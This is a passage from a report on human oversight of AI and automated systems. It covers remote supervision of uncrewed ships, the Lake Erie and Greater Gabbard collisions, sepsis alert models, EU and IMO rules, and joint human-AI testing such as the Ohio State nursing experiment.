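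The company can also give the supervisor more time to intervene. Detecting vessels at 2.5 miles would restore the lost 90 seconds. If the ship slowed down as soon as the delay exceeded a limit, and the closing speed fell to 15 knots, closing from 2 miles to 1 would take 4 minutes instead of 3.

A remote supervisor cannot intervene if the connection fails completely. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN studied remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that it is not yet feasible without significant safeguards. Its critical concern was a total loss of the data connection. MARIN concluded that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel can hold a safe position or track by itself.

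### How long people take to take over

The 120 seconds in the budget are invented, and measured times vary widely. Early experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, which resembles a takeover from an automated ship. The captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Nine said they needed 5 minutes, and the longest answer was 10. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

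Captains estimated that they had an average of 8.1 minutes to avert the danger during their most stressful call. That is enough for a captain who needs 3 minutes, but in the example above, those 3 minutes would take up all the available time. The survey relied on memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which someone at a console on shore does not have to make. However, the captains had a colleague to tell them what was happening, while a supervisor on shore may have only messages and alarms. In the most stressful situations, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's messages and alarms that way.

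Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that remote operators also lack the physical cues they would have on board. An officer on the bridge can feel the ship roll or hear an engine change. A remote supervisor can notice such changes only if the designer puts them on a display.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise autonomous ferries from shore in a simulator. Each participant had to intervene twice. In the first case, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the event and take over. The researchers varied five factors.

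| What varied | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| One vessel or three | Worse with three |
| 60 or 20 seconds to act | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support or none | Worse without it |
| 5 or 30 minutes of watching beforehand | More time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance |
| Navigators or video gamers | Neither group did better overall |

The result on watching time offers limited reassurance, because the experiment could not show what happens in the sixth hour of a shift. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, people can keep effective attention on a quiet display for at most about thirty minutes. The similar results for gamers and navigators come from two short simulated events, and do not show that a gamer could plan a voyage or deal with an engine fire.

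Companies have an incentive to give each supervisor several ships, because having a supervisor for every ship saves little labour. Suppose each ship needs the supervisor's full attention twice an hour, for 3 minutes each time. A supervisor with one ship is always available when it needs attention. With three ships, the other two occupy the supervisor for 12 minutes an hour, so about one time in five a ship needs attention while the supervisor is busy. The average wait in those cases is 1.5 minutes, which takes as much out of the time budget as the delayed display. Delays could be worse in practice, because fog or a busy strait can make all three ships need attention at once.

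Massterly, a Norwegian company that runs a remote operations centre, is gradually increasing the number of vessels each operator supervises. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the company got approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator in October, then began a trial with three in February 2026. The vessels in the trial still had bridge teams on board, so it does not yet test one person supervising three uncrewed ships.

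### Letting a model steer until the supervisor is ready

A ship can also gain time by taking a safe action on its own until a person takes over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can choose that action. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works with positions and distances, so it may detect a buoy with a blue and white flag without recognising that the flag means divers are in the water.

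Their system works in four steps:

1. An alarm reports that something unusual is in view.
2. Conventional software finds the water in the camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of the shore and other obstacles.
3. The model picks one path or tells the boat to hold its position. If it gives no valid answer, the boat holds its position.
4. The boat follows the path at 1 knot until a person takes over with a joystick, which works at any time.

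The model therefore cannot invent a manoeuvre, and a person can overrule it at once. The researchers tested it on 40 harbour scenes with diving flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs. They added the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged which actions were acceptable in each scene.

| Method | Acceptable choices | 95% confidence interval | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
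| Best model (majority of three answers) | 68% | 52–80% | 16 seconds |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 35–65% | Almost none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31–60% | Almost none |

The model did better than the fixed rules, although the confidence intervals overlap, and its choice was unacceptable in about 13 of the 40 scenes. It was better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. The most common weakness was handling small objects. When models missed a diving flag, they sometimes still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so a supervisor could read sensible advice from a model that had not recognised the danger.

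Slower models were only slightly better at understanding the scenes. The best scored 0.87 out of 1 and took 59 seconds, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. In a real emergency, the extra time would probably matter more than the 0.04 gain in score. These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are probably out of date. The design is likely to last longer, because it limits what a model of any quality can do.

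The researchers also tried the whole sequence five times on a small research vessel in a harbour, with operators in a control centre on shore. It worked each time, although the model took about 30 seconds. The researchers triggered the alarm by hand, so the runs did not test whether the system would notice the danger. The operators wanted to see at all times who was in control. They also wanted hazards marked on the camera picture, shorter text, and the time when the system last saw the hazard. The "lost" mark for the fishing boat would meet the last request.

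The system responded to uncertainty and most technical failures by holding position. This is a good default near a dock, but it depends on other vessels seeing the boat and avoiding it.

### A collision on Lake Erie

That assumption failed on 10 August 2024, when a motorboat ran over an uncrewed research vessel that was holding position on Lake Erie. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US science agency, was using the vessel to collect water samples about 5 nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The NTSB published its report in October 2026.

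The vessel, a SeaTrac SP-48, was about 16 feet long and shaped like a surfboard. It was in "adapted hold" mode, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. Its remote pilot was working from home with the vessel's navigation cameras off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). At about 19:12, a 45-foot motorboat approached at about 20 knots. Its operator had six decades of boating experience but never saw the research vessel, which had about a foot of hull above the water in three-foot waves.

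The impact threw the operator to the deck and caused minor injuries. The research vessel jammed in one of the boat's propellers and was a total loss, valued at $186,000. Damage to the boat came to about $100,000.

Electronic equipment did not help either. The boat's radar was off, but the fibreglass research vessel would probably have returned little of its signal anyway. The boat was not using AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their positions, which would have shown the research vessel. The rules did not require a boat of that size to use radar or AIS. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, adds that the boat's operator was not listening to the radio. The research vessel had no horn or other way to sound a warning.

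The remote pilot therefore failed to meet the conditions for oversight, for reasons that had little to do with skill. The cameras were off, so the pilot could not see approaching boats. No one would have heard a radio warning, so the only obvious remedy was to move the vessel. A boat at 20 knots covers half a mile in 90 seconds, so the pilot would have had to be watching already. The NTSB concluded that this passive monitoring was insufficient in an area recreational boats often use.

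Under the link-removal test, switching on the cameras would not have been enough, because the pilot would also have had to watch the video. Even an attentive pilot might have seen the boat too late, since a camera on such a low vessel has a poor view among three-foot waves. Making the vessel easier to see would probably have been more effective, because it would have given the boat's operator a chance to steer away without the pilot's help.

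The NTSB made six recommendations. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, and Swanson report them as follows:

- The US Coast Guard should set national standards for how easily others can detect uncrewed vessels and how these vessels avoid collisions, and should write the standards into federal regulations.
- NOAA should make its vessels easy enough to detect, test them with the kinds of traffic they will meet, and require monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, mode and location.
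- SeaTrac should make the SP-48 more visible, as far as practicable.

The recommendation on monitoring is the most useful for other operators because it bases the supervisor's duties on what the vessel can do. The vessel could not assess traffic or avoid a collision, although NOAA (2024) called it "autonomous" in its first notice of the accident. AI played no part in the published account of the accident. The vessel followed a fixed rule and produced no wrong output, but nobody was keeping a proper lookout.

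### What is known about *Iceni Legend* and X18

A similar collision took place off England a year later, but the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has released only basic facts about it, in its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026).

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, *Iceni Legend* and the uncrewed vessel X18 collided at the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles off Felixstowe. *Iceni Legend*, 22.4 metres long, was taking workers to a wind turbine and had six people on board. X18, 4.58 metres long, was surveying underwater. The sky was clear, the sun was low and the swell was half a metre. Nobody was hurt. *Iceni Legend* took on water at the bow but returned to port without help. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

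MAIB has finished investigating and is drafting its full report. It has looked at whether the vessels could see and communicate with each other but has not published a cause. It has also not said how X18 was steered or supervised, so it is unknown whether AI played any part.

### Sepsis alerts and the limits of attention

In a hospital, the supervisor usually has more than 3 minutes to intervene but must watch many patients. An alert system can fail by finding too few sick patients. It can also fail by sending staff to check too many healthy ones, because every alert takes attention away from other patients.

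The best-known example of a model that raises many alerts and still misses many cases is a sepsis model made by Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of the model, which is a test on patients from outside its development. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and 2,552 of the patients developed sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, yet it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis.

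For every 1,000 stays, this means about 181 alerts, 22 for patients with sepsis and 159 for patients without it. Another 44 patients with sepsis got no alert. If each alert took 10 minutes to check, staff would spend 30 hours checking alerts, more than 26 of them on patients without sepsis.

Doctors were also already treating many of the patients the model correctly identified. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. Checking 38 alerts takes more than six hours. Spending that time to start one patient's treatment earlier may be worthwhile if the hospital has staff to spare. On a ward without spare staff, the checks delay other patients' care, and nurses learn that about seven in eight alerts are false.

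These figures describe the model before Epic revised it in 2022. Epic changed how the model defined the start of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues tested the earlier version at Michigan. When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it 87 per cent of the time. When they used only predictions from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, this fell to 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that tests a newer model should therefore count only the alerts that come before staff act.

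A different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has had better results. In a 2022 study of five US hospitals, Adams, Henry and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In a companion study, the system identified 82 per cent of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those they evaluated.

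At that rate, more than one in three of a clinician's checks finds a patient who seems to have sepsis, which gives the clinician more reason to check the next alert. The comparison with Epic's model is rough because a clinician's confirmation differs from a diagnosis taken from the records. The study was also not randomised, so clinicians may have responded faster to patients who were easier to diagnose and treat. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that sells the system. The study still suggests that a good alert needs a prompt response, and hospitals need enough staff to provide one.

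A hospital can plan this as an alert budget. Suppose a ward's night staff can spare an hour for alerts, enough for six 10-minute checks. If the threshold produces an average of six alerts a night, and alerts come independently of one another, the staff will get more than six on about 39 per cent of nights. With an average of four, this falls to about 11 per cent, but the model misses more patients, so the hospital may prefer to pay for more staff time. It should make that choice before it sets the threshold, instead of leaving each nurse to decide which alerts to ignore.

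### What the EU and IMO rules require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of the conditions for oversight in "high-risk" systems, which include much of the AI in medical devices. Article 13 covers what the supplier must tell the organisation using the system, and Article 14 covers human oversight. The IMO's code for autonomous cargo ships has been in effect since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. Christensen and colleagues quote several provisions from a draft of the code, so the final wording may differ.

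| What the supervisor needs | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | IMO code, in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Instructions on the system's accuracy, limits and risks; a design that lets people interpret its output and detect anomalies | The system detects that it has left the conditions for which it was designed, and notifies the crew and the operator |
| To act | People can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system | People can override the navigation system at all times and take control immediately; it cannot change the voyage plan without approval |
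| To have time | No minimum time | The ship enters a predefined fallback state |

The draft code deals more directly with time, because a fallback state protects the ship while the supervisor works out what has happened. The AI Act does more to prepare the supervisor. Article 14 requires a design that helps people stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But a nurse with the authority to overrule a score also needs time to examine it.

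As adopted in 2024, the AI Act set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A hospital should check which date is in force before it relies on a supplier's legal duty. Shipping companies cannot rely on Articles 13 and 14 for ships' equipment, because the Act leaves marine equipment to separate EU legislation.

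The rules also leave gaps for small vessels. X18 and the Lake Erie vessel were far too small to fall under the IMO code, which addresses cargo ships. In the United States, the NTSB found no industry-wide standards for the visibility and collision avoidance of uncrewed vessels. Swanson reports that the Coast Guard had been drafting policies since 2020 and 2021 but had not published them when the NTSB's report came out.

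### Does a required supervisor make a system safer?

Critics object that such rules require a supervisor without evidence that supervision works. The policy researcher Ben Green, whose work Sterz and colleagues discuss, analysed 41 policy documents on the use of algorithms. Green argues that people often fail to correct an algorithm's errors, and that requiring human supervision can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

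Clinicians miss many errors even after training, and neither article of the AI Act sets a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. A supplier could therefore provide clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the supervisors could still miss most of the serious errors.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators did detect automated systems' mistakes, and research has identified factors that help them. In one promising design, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. It also saves people's attention, but nobody checks the answer when the only one in the set is wrong.

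The AI Act requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and a stop button that nobody has time to press would arguably not meet that requirement. Without the rules, a supplier could sell a system that nobody can override. These are good reasons to keep the requirement, but they do not justify counting the supervisor as a safeguard before anyone has measured which errors the supervisor catches.

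An organisation can collect that evidence without depending on supervision from the start. Massterly's bridge teams stayed on board while one person on shore took on a third vessel. Similarly, a hospital could introduce a new score but keep its existing schedule of checks for several months, and lengthen the intervals between checks only if nurses show they can catch the errors that matter.

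## Testing people and AI together when the AI is wrong

Before a hospital or shipping company relies on staff to catch an AI's errors, it has to find out what they do when the AI is wrong. Two common kinds of test don't show this. A benchmark counts how many cases the model gets right with nobody supervising it. In a usability test, people try the system and say whether they find it clear and convenient, usually while it is working properly.

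### Why the usual tests miss the problem

A model's benchmark score does not determine how well people will do when they use it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, cites a task in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. If people had been better at choosing when to overrule the AI, the two together could have scored above 73 per cent, even with the same separate scores.

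A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) criticises the practice of judging a model unfit because it scores low on a safety benchmark, without considering how its errors would combine with people's errors. A lookout system that misses one fishing boat in ten would fail most benchmarks, but it could still help an officer who tends to miss different boats.

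Usability tests have the opposite weakness, because they measure people while the system is right. For example, seafarers in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* said whether they would override the assistant, but they received only correct advice. Jose and colleagues' simulation assumed that the software knew every vessel's exact position, so the officers never saw it lose track of one. *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual rules of thumb for usability need additions now that machines act less like passive tools.

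### An experiment with nurses and nursing students

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested people and AI together across the whole range from good to bad predictions. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses.

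Each participant reviewed ten real past cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely. A chart showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The participant then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. There were four conditions:

- no AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations by the AI that highlighted relevant data on the chart
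- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants with AI predictions did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations without predictions had a similar but weaker effect.

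A loss can exceed 100 per cent because the measure is based on the gap between people's concern for emergency patients and their concern for other patients, not on the share of right answers. If, for example, average concern without AI were 7 for emergencies and 4 for the others, the gap would be 3 points. A 100 per cent loss would reduce that gap to zero, and a larger loss would mean that people were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies.

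| Result compared with no AI | Concern for emergencies | Concern for other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% better | 7.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 100% worse | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 120% worse | 5.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 |

At a loss of 100 per cent, people can no longer tell emergencies from other patients. Above 100 per cent, they worry more about safe patients than about emergencies, so a nurse who used their ratings to decide whom to visit first would do worse than one who chose at random.

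The percentages describe the two ends of the range, and most predictions fall between them. They also depend on how well people do without AI. If the gap without AI were only 1 point, a loss of 120 per cent would be a change of 1.2 points on the scale. Participants rated their concern without having to act on it, and a slightly worried nurse might still check on the patient, so the experiment does not show how often people would catch the AI's errors.

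On their own, the nurses and the algorithm had different strengths, but the nurses did not make up for the algorithm's weaknesses when they used it. Participants who saw its misleading predictions consistently misjudged cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. The researchers do not think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

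The annotations sometimes pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. But according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Designers can therefore learn little from the experiment about how annotations would work beside a less conspicuous prediction.

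### Joint activity testing

The experiment used a method that the Ohio State group calls joint activity testing. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as evaluating how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. Testers plot joint performance against difficulty and examine both its average and how it declines.

Suppose two displays for the ward's score go through the same test. With one, nurses make the right decision in 90 per cent of easy cases, 80 per cent of moderate ones and 70 per cent of hard ones. With the other, the figures are 98, 97 and 45 per cent. Both average 80 per cent, but performance with the second display drops sharply in the hard cases, which the group calls brittleness. The graph is also meant to help testers predict performance in cases harder than any they tried. Such predictions are more convincing when the harder cases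 involve more of the same difficulty, such as a noisier reading, than when they involve a new kind of failure, such as a score that belongs to another patient. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* lists commercial uses for the method, so the university has an interest in its success.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements that follow from the nursing experiment. An organisation should evaluate people and AI together, and do so across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

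### A test plan for the ward

A hospital can turn these requirements into a procedure:

1. Choose past cases in which the model did well, did moderately and did badly, and in which the right answer is now known.
2. Include an unaided condition, so that staff judge the same cases with and without the AI.
3. Record the first judgement, the advice and the final judgement.
4. Set the acceptance limit before anyone sees the results.
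5. Report the results separately for good, middling and bad advice.

The bad cases should cover different causes of error, including the blind spots found by the hazard analysis. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes an example from aviation. Pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion, and in one scenario the AI aid favoured Hanover because it did not account for heavy traffic there. Six of the eight pilots who saw the AI's recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who worked without the AI. With two other designs of the aid, four and three pilots out of eight made the same mistake.

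The third step shows why people went wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, calls it "negative consultation" when a person abandons a correct first judgement after seeing wrong output. If this explains most missed errors, the display or the staff's trust in it needs to change. If the first judgement was already wrong, staff may need better information or training. Asking for a first judgement may itself make people more resistant to bad advice, so a ward that does not plan to ask for one in daily use should ask only a separate group of nurses for one during testing. Otherwise, it will measure a catch rate that it will not get in practice.

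For the invented ward, the test could use 30 past patients. The model scored 10 clearly right, 6 right but within a point of a threshold, 10 too low when they needed urgent care, and 4 too high. Twenty nurses would each decide which patients need urgent assessment. Ten nurses would see the score for one half of each group, and the other ten would see it for the other half, with only the chart for the rest. Each patient would then be judged both with and without the score, but no nurse would judge the same patient twice. At two minutes a patient, the test would take each nurse an hour, and together the nurses would make 100 decisions while seeing a score that is too low.

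The acceptance limit should depend on how much harm the hospital is willing to accept. In every 1,000 scores, the model gives 4 that are too low for a patient who needs urgent care. If the hospital will accept no more than 1 of these 4 getting through, nurses must catch at least 75 per cent. There must also be a limit on needless assessments, because nurses could otherwise pass the test by calling the doctor for every patient. The hospital might require nurses to do at least as well when the model's score is right as they do without the model.

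### What 20 wrong outputs can prove

A small test leaves the catch rate very uncertain. The table shows the 95 per cent confidence interval when people catch 80 per cent of the wrong outputs, assuming each decision is independent.

| Wrong outputs shown | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56–94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% |

If staff catch 80 per cent of 20 wrong outputs, the share of errors they miss in general could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to almost half. Even catching all 20 would not establish a catch rate of 90 per cent, because the confidence interval would start at 83 per cent. The pilots' experiment was similarly imprecise. Pilots who saw recommendations were six times as likely to overlook the traffic as those without AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39 times.

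The number of wrong outputs in the test affects the pass mark. Suppose the ward wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing nurses whose true catch rate is only 75 per cent. With 20 wrong outputs, the pass mark would be 19. Nurses with a true catch rate of 85 per cent are comfortably good enough, but they would pass only about 18 per cent of the time. With 100 wrong outputs, the pass mark would be 83, and the same nurses would pass about 76 per cent of the time.

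The 100 decisions in the plan provide somewhat less information than 100 independent ones, because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is a modest 0.1, they provide about as much information as 70 independent decisions, and the pass mark rises to about 85. The decisions also cover only ten patients. Adding nurses would make the estimated catch rate for those ten more precise, but the hospital would need more patients to learn about other mistakes the model makes.

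The results might look like this, again with invented figures.

| Model's score | Right decisions without the score | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly right | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Right, but near a threshold | 45 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Too low | 88 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Too high | 32 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

If 90 per cent of the ward's scores are clearly right and 8 per cent are right but near a threshold, the score raises the nurses' average accuracy from about 80 to about 90 per cent. The model still fails the test, because the nurses caught only 66 of the 100 scores that were too low, far short of the required 85. They missed 34 of these patients with the score and 12 in the unaided condition, so about 22 of the misses came from the model's influence. Evaluators who reported only average accuracy would recommend the model despite these misses.

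### A diagnostic assistant in primary care

A simulation of general practice published in September 2026 has several features of such a test. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors each hold 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The patients came from a pool of 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions and examinations. In the other 120, the doctors had neither the assistant nor reference material.

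At the end, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other doctors judged them without knowing whether the assistant had been visible. The list included the right diagnosis in 65 per cent of consultations without the assistant and 75 per cent with it. Adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

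The assistant also ran in the background when the doctor could not see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached its wrong answer by themselves. Other tests could copy this design. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the suggestion visible (57 per cent) and in 19 of 47 with it hidden (40 per cent). Without the second figure, it would look as if the AI had misled doctors 29 times, although many of them would probably have made the same mistake anyway. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, and was not statistically significant.

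The published counts also allow a comparison closer to a catch rate. Subtraction gives the following figures, assuming that every right first diagnosis counted as a match when the assistant was also right.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | First diagnosis right, suggestion hidden | First diagnosis right, suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

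The pattern resembles that of the nursing experiment, with a gain when the AI is right and a loss of similar size when it is wrong. By the break-even formula, the assistant would improve first diagnoses overall if it was wrong in fewer than about half of the consultations, and it was wrong in 38 per cent. These figures are unadjusted and come from small groups, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

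The assistant helped most with the hardest quarter of the cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, it lowered accuracy by 8 points. Part of this contrast may be an artefact of how Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case. They counted a case as easy if doctors without the assistant usually got it right, so some cases will have counted as easy only because those doctors were lucky. Still, nurses' performance in the Ohio State experiment also fell most on the cases where they needed the least help, so a hospital should include some easy cases with wrong advice in any test.

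The doctors rated the assistant 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.5 for satisfaction. A usability test would have ended with these very good scores.

The simulation does not show how the assistant compares with ordinary practice, where doctors can look things up or ask a colleague. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The consultations took place in April and May 2025 with models from the GPT-4o family, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

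### Tests with ship's officers

No published test of ship's navigators seems to include both an unaided condition and AI advice ranging from good to bad, as the nursing experiment did. The closest test used a bridge simulator and traffic from real ferry crossings of Norway's Storfjord. Seven deck officers each supervised an autonomous container ship through eight encounters. In each encounter, the ship proposed a manoeuvre, and the officer had one to two minutes to accept it or take over. Some of the proposals were dangerous or poor, and independent experts judged that the officer needed to take over in half of the encounters.

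The officers differed widely in how often they took over. One did so in seven encounters, including all four where it was necessary and three where it was not. Another took over only twice. How well they thought they understood the system's reasoning had no clear connection with how often they were right. In one encounter, five of the seven took over needlessly, and two of them steered into a close-quarters situation without realising it. Because taking over can itself create danger, a maritime test has to keep following the ship afterwards. The trial had seven officers, used manoeuvres that the researchers had scripted and included no unaided runs, so it cannot show how a real system's errors would change navigators' decisions.

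Two larger simulator experiments tested seafarers with faulty equipment or false data rather than wrong AI advice. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), 60 officers and cadets each kept a 30-minute watch with the autopilot on and paperwork to fill in. After 12.5 minutes the gyrocompass began to drift, and the ship turned to port by one degree a minute, while the main display still showed the planned course. A second gyrocompass gave the true heading. An alarm sounded 12.5 minutes after the fault began, when the ship had left its track.

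Only 18 of the 60 participants recognised the fault, nine of them before the alarm. Just before the watch, half of the participants had seen a five-minute video on situation awareness, automation bias and complacency, and the other half a video on how the equipment works. In the first group, 50 per cent recognised the fault, compared with 10 per cent in the second. This is a large effect for five minutes of training, but nobody tested whether it lasts until the next day, and there was no group without a video. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants who had missed the fault scored slightly better on situation awareness than those who had found it, so a shipping company could not have used the scores to identify who could catch an error.

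In *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (2026), 61 qualified seafarers took a simulated ship through the Istanbul Strait while false satellite signals corrupted its position data. Those briefed on cyber-attacks relied less on the main electronic display, cross-checked more and completed the passage safely more often than those given a routine briefing.

A test of AI advice could reuse the gradual error, the contradicting source and the ordinary workload that both experiments used. A shipping company could replace the drifting compass with collision-avoidance software that has lost track of a fishing boat. The test would also need runs in which the software is right and runs without it.

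### How far the results carry over to real work

Nearly all the participants in the nursing experiment were students, who may be easier to mislead than nurses with years on a ward. The researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience and argue that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Veitch and colleagues similarly found that navigators supervised ferries no better than gamers. But in the mammography experiment, experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than novices, so it remains unclear whether experience helps. Students are suitable for comparing two designs early on, when dozens of participants are needed. Before deciding whether to put a system into use, a hospital should test it with the staff who will use it.

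Tests also contain far more errors than real work, which probably inflates the catch rate. Nearly half of the scores in the ward's test plan are wrong, compared with 2 per cent in real use. The hospital could begin with a long run of correct scores, but 40 of them at two minutes each would add 80 minutes for every nurse. Doing this with only a few nurses would take less time and still show how far their catch rate falls.

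Participants who know they are in a test may also be more alert than usual. The researchers who tested the 60 seafarers expect even fewer to notice the drift at sea. But a simulation can also make errors harder to catch, because a nurse who sees only a chart cannot notice that a patient looks grey. In *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues include "naturalistic" among the qualities an evaluation should have. For ward nurses, this would mean a simulated shift with other patients, interruptions and the chance to walk to the bedside.

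The most practical objection to this method is its cost. The Ohio State researchers accept that it is slower and more expensive than an automated evaluation of the model, and that it takes expertise, but they argue that it is currently the only reliable way to predict how people and AI will perform together. They are also developing software for writing test cases and a guide to simpler analyses, so that organisations can test earlier, while changes are still affordable. Most of their earlier tests had only 20 to 30 participants.

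"Only reliable" is a strong claim from the people who developed the method, and nobody has yet shown that its results predict harm on real wards. But the test takes modest effort compared with the harm it could prevent. The ward's plan needs 20 hours of nursing time, plus the work of choosing cases and analysing the results. A small test can also be enough to reject a system. If nurses catch only 8 of 20 wrong scores, the interval runs from 19 to 64 per cent, so the hospital knows that they fall short of 75 per cent.

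### Why fixing the failures found is not enough

In AI Frontiers, the Ohio State researchers warn against relying on correcting the model whenever a test reveals a failure. No test covers every situation, so other failures remain, and a patch can introduce new ones. The researchers would instead put the effort into helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

Suppose the test shows that the ward's model scores patients too low if they take a drug that slows the pulse. The developer corrects this, which removes a quarter of the scores that are too low and leaves 3 per 1,000. If nurses still catch 66 per cent of these, they miss about 1 per 1,000, compared with 1.4 before. Changing the display so that nurses catch 85 per cent would reduce the number missed to 0.6 without any change to the model, and it could also help with errors the test did not include. Doing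 both would reduce it to about 0.45.

According to Ohio State University, the group's first principle for such a display is that a machine should show how its picture of the situation differs from reality, even when it cannot detect the difference itself. A model cannot warn of an error it has not detected, but the screen can still show the pulse over the past six hours and the time of each reading, so that the nurse can see a trend that the score does not reflect. The red bar in the experiment is a reason to test this display too, since people may ignore the evidence if the score is much more prominent.

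After any change, the hospital has to repeat the test with new patients, because the developer has seen the original ten, and a model adjusted to get them right may do no better on others.

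## Monitoring the system in use

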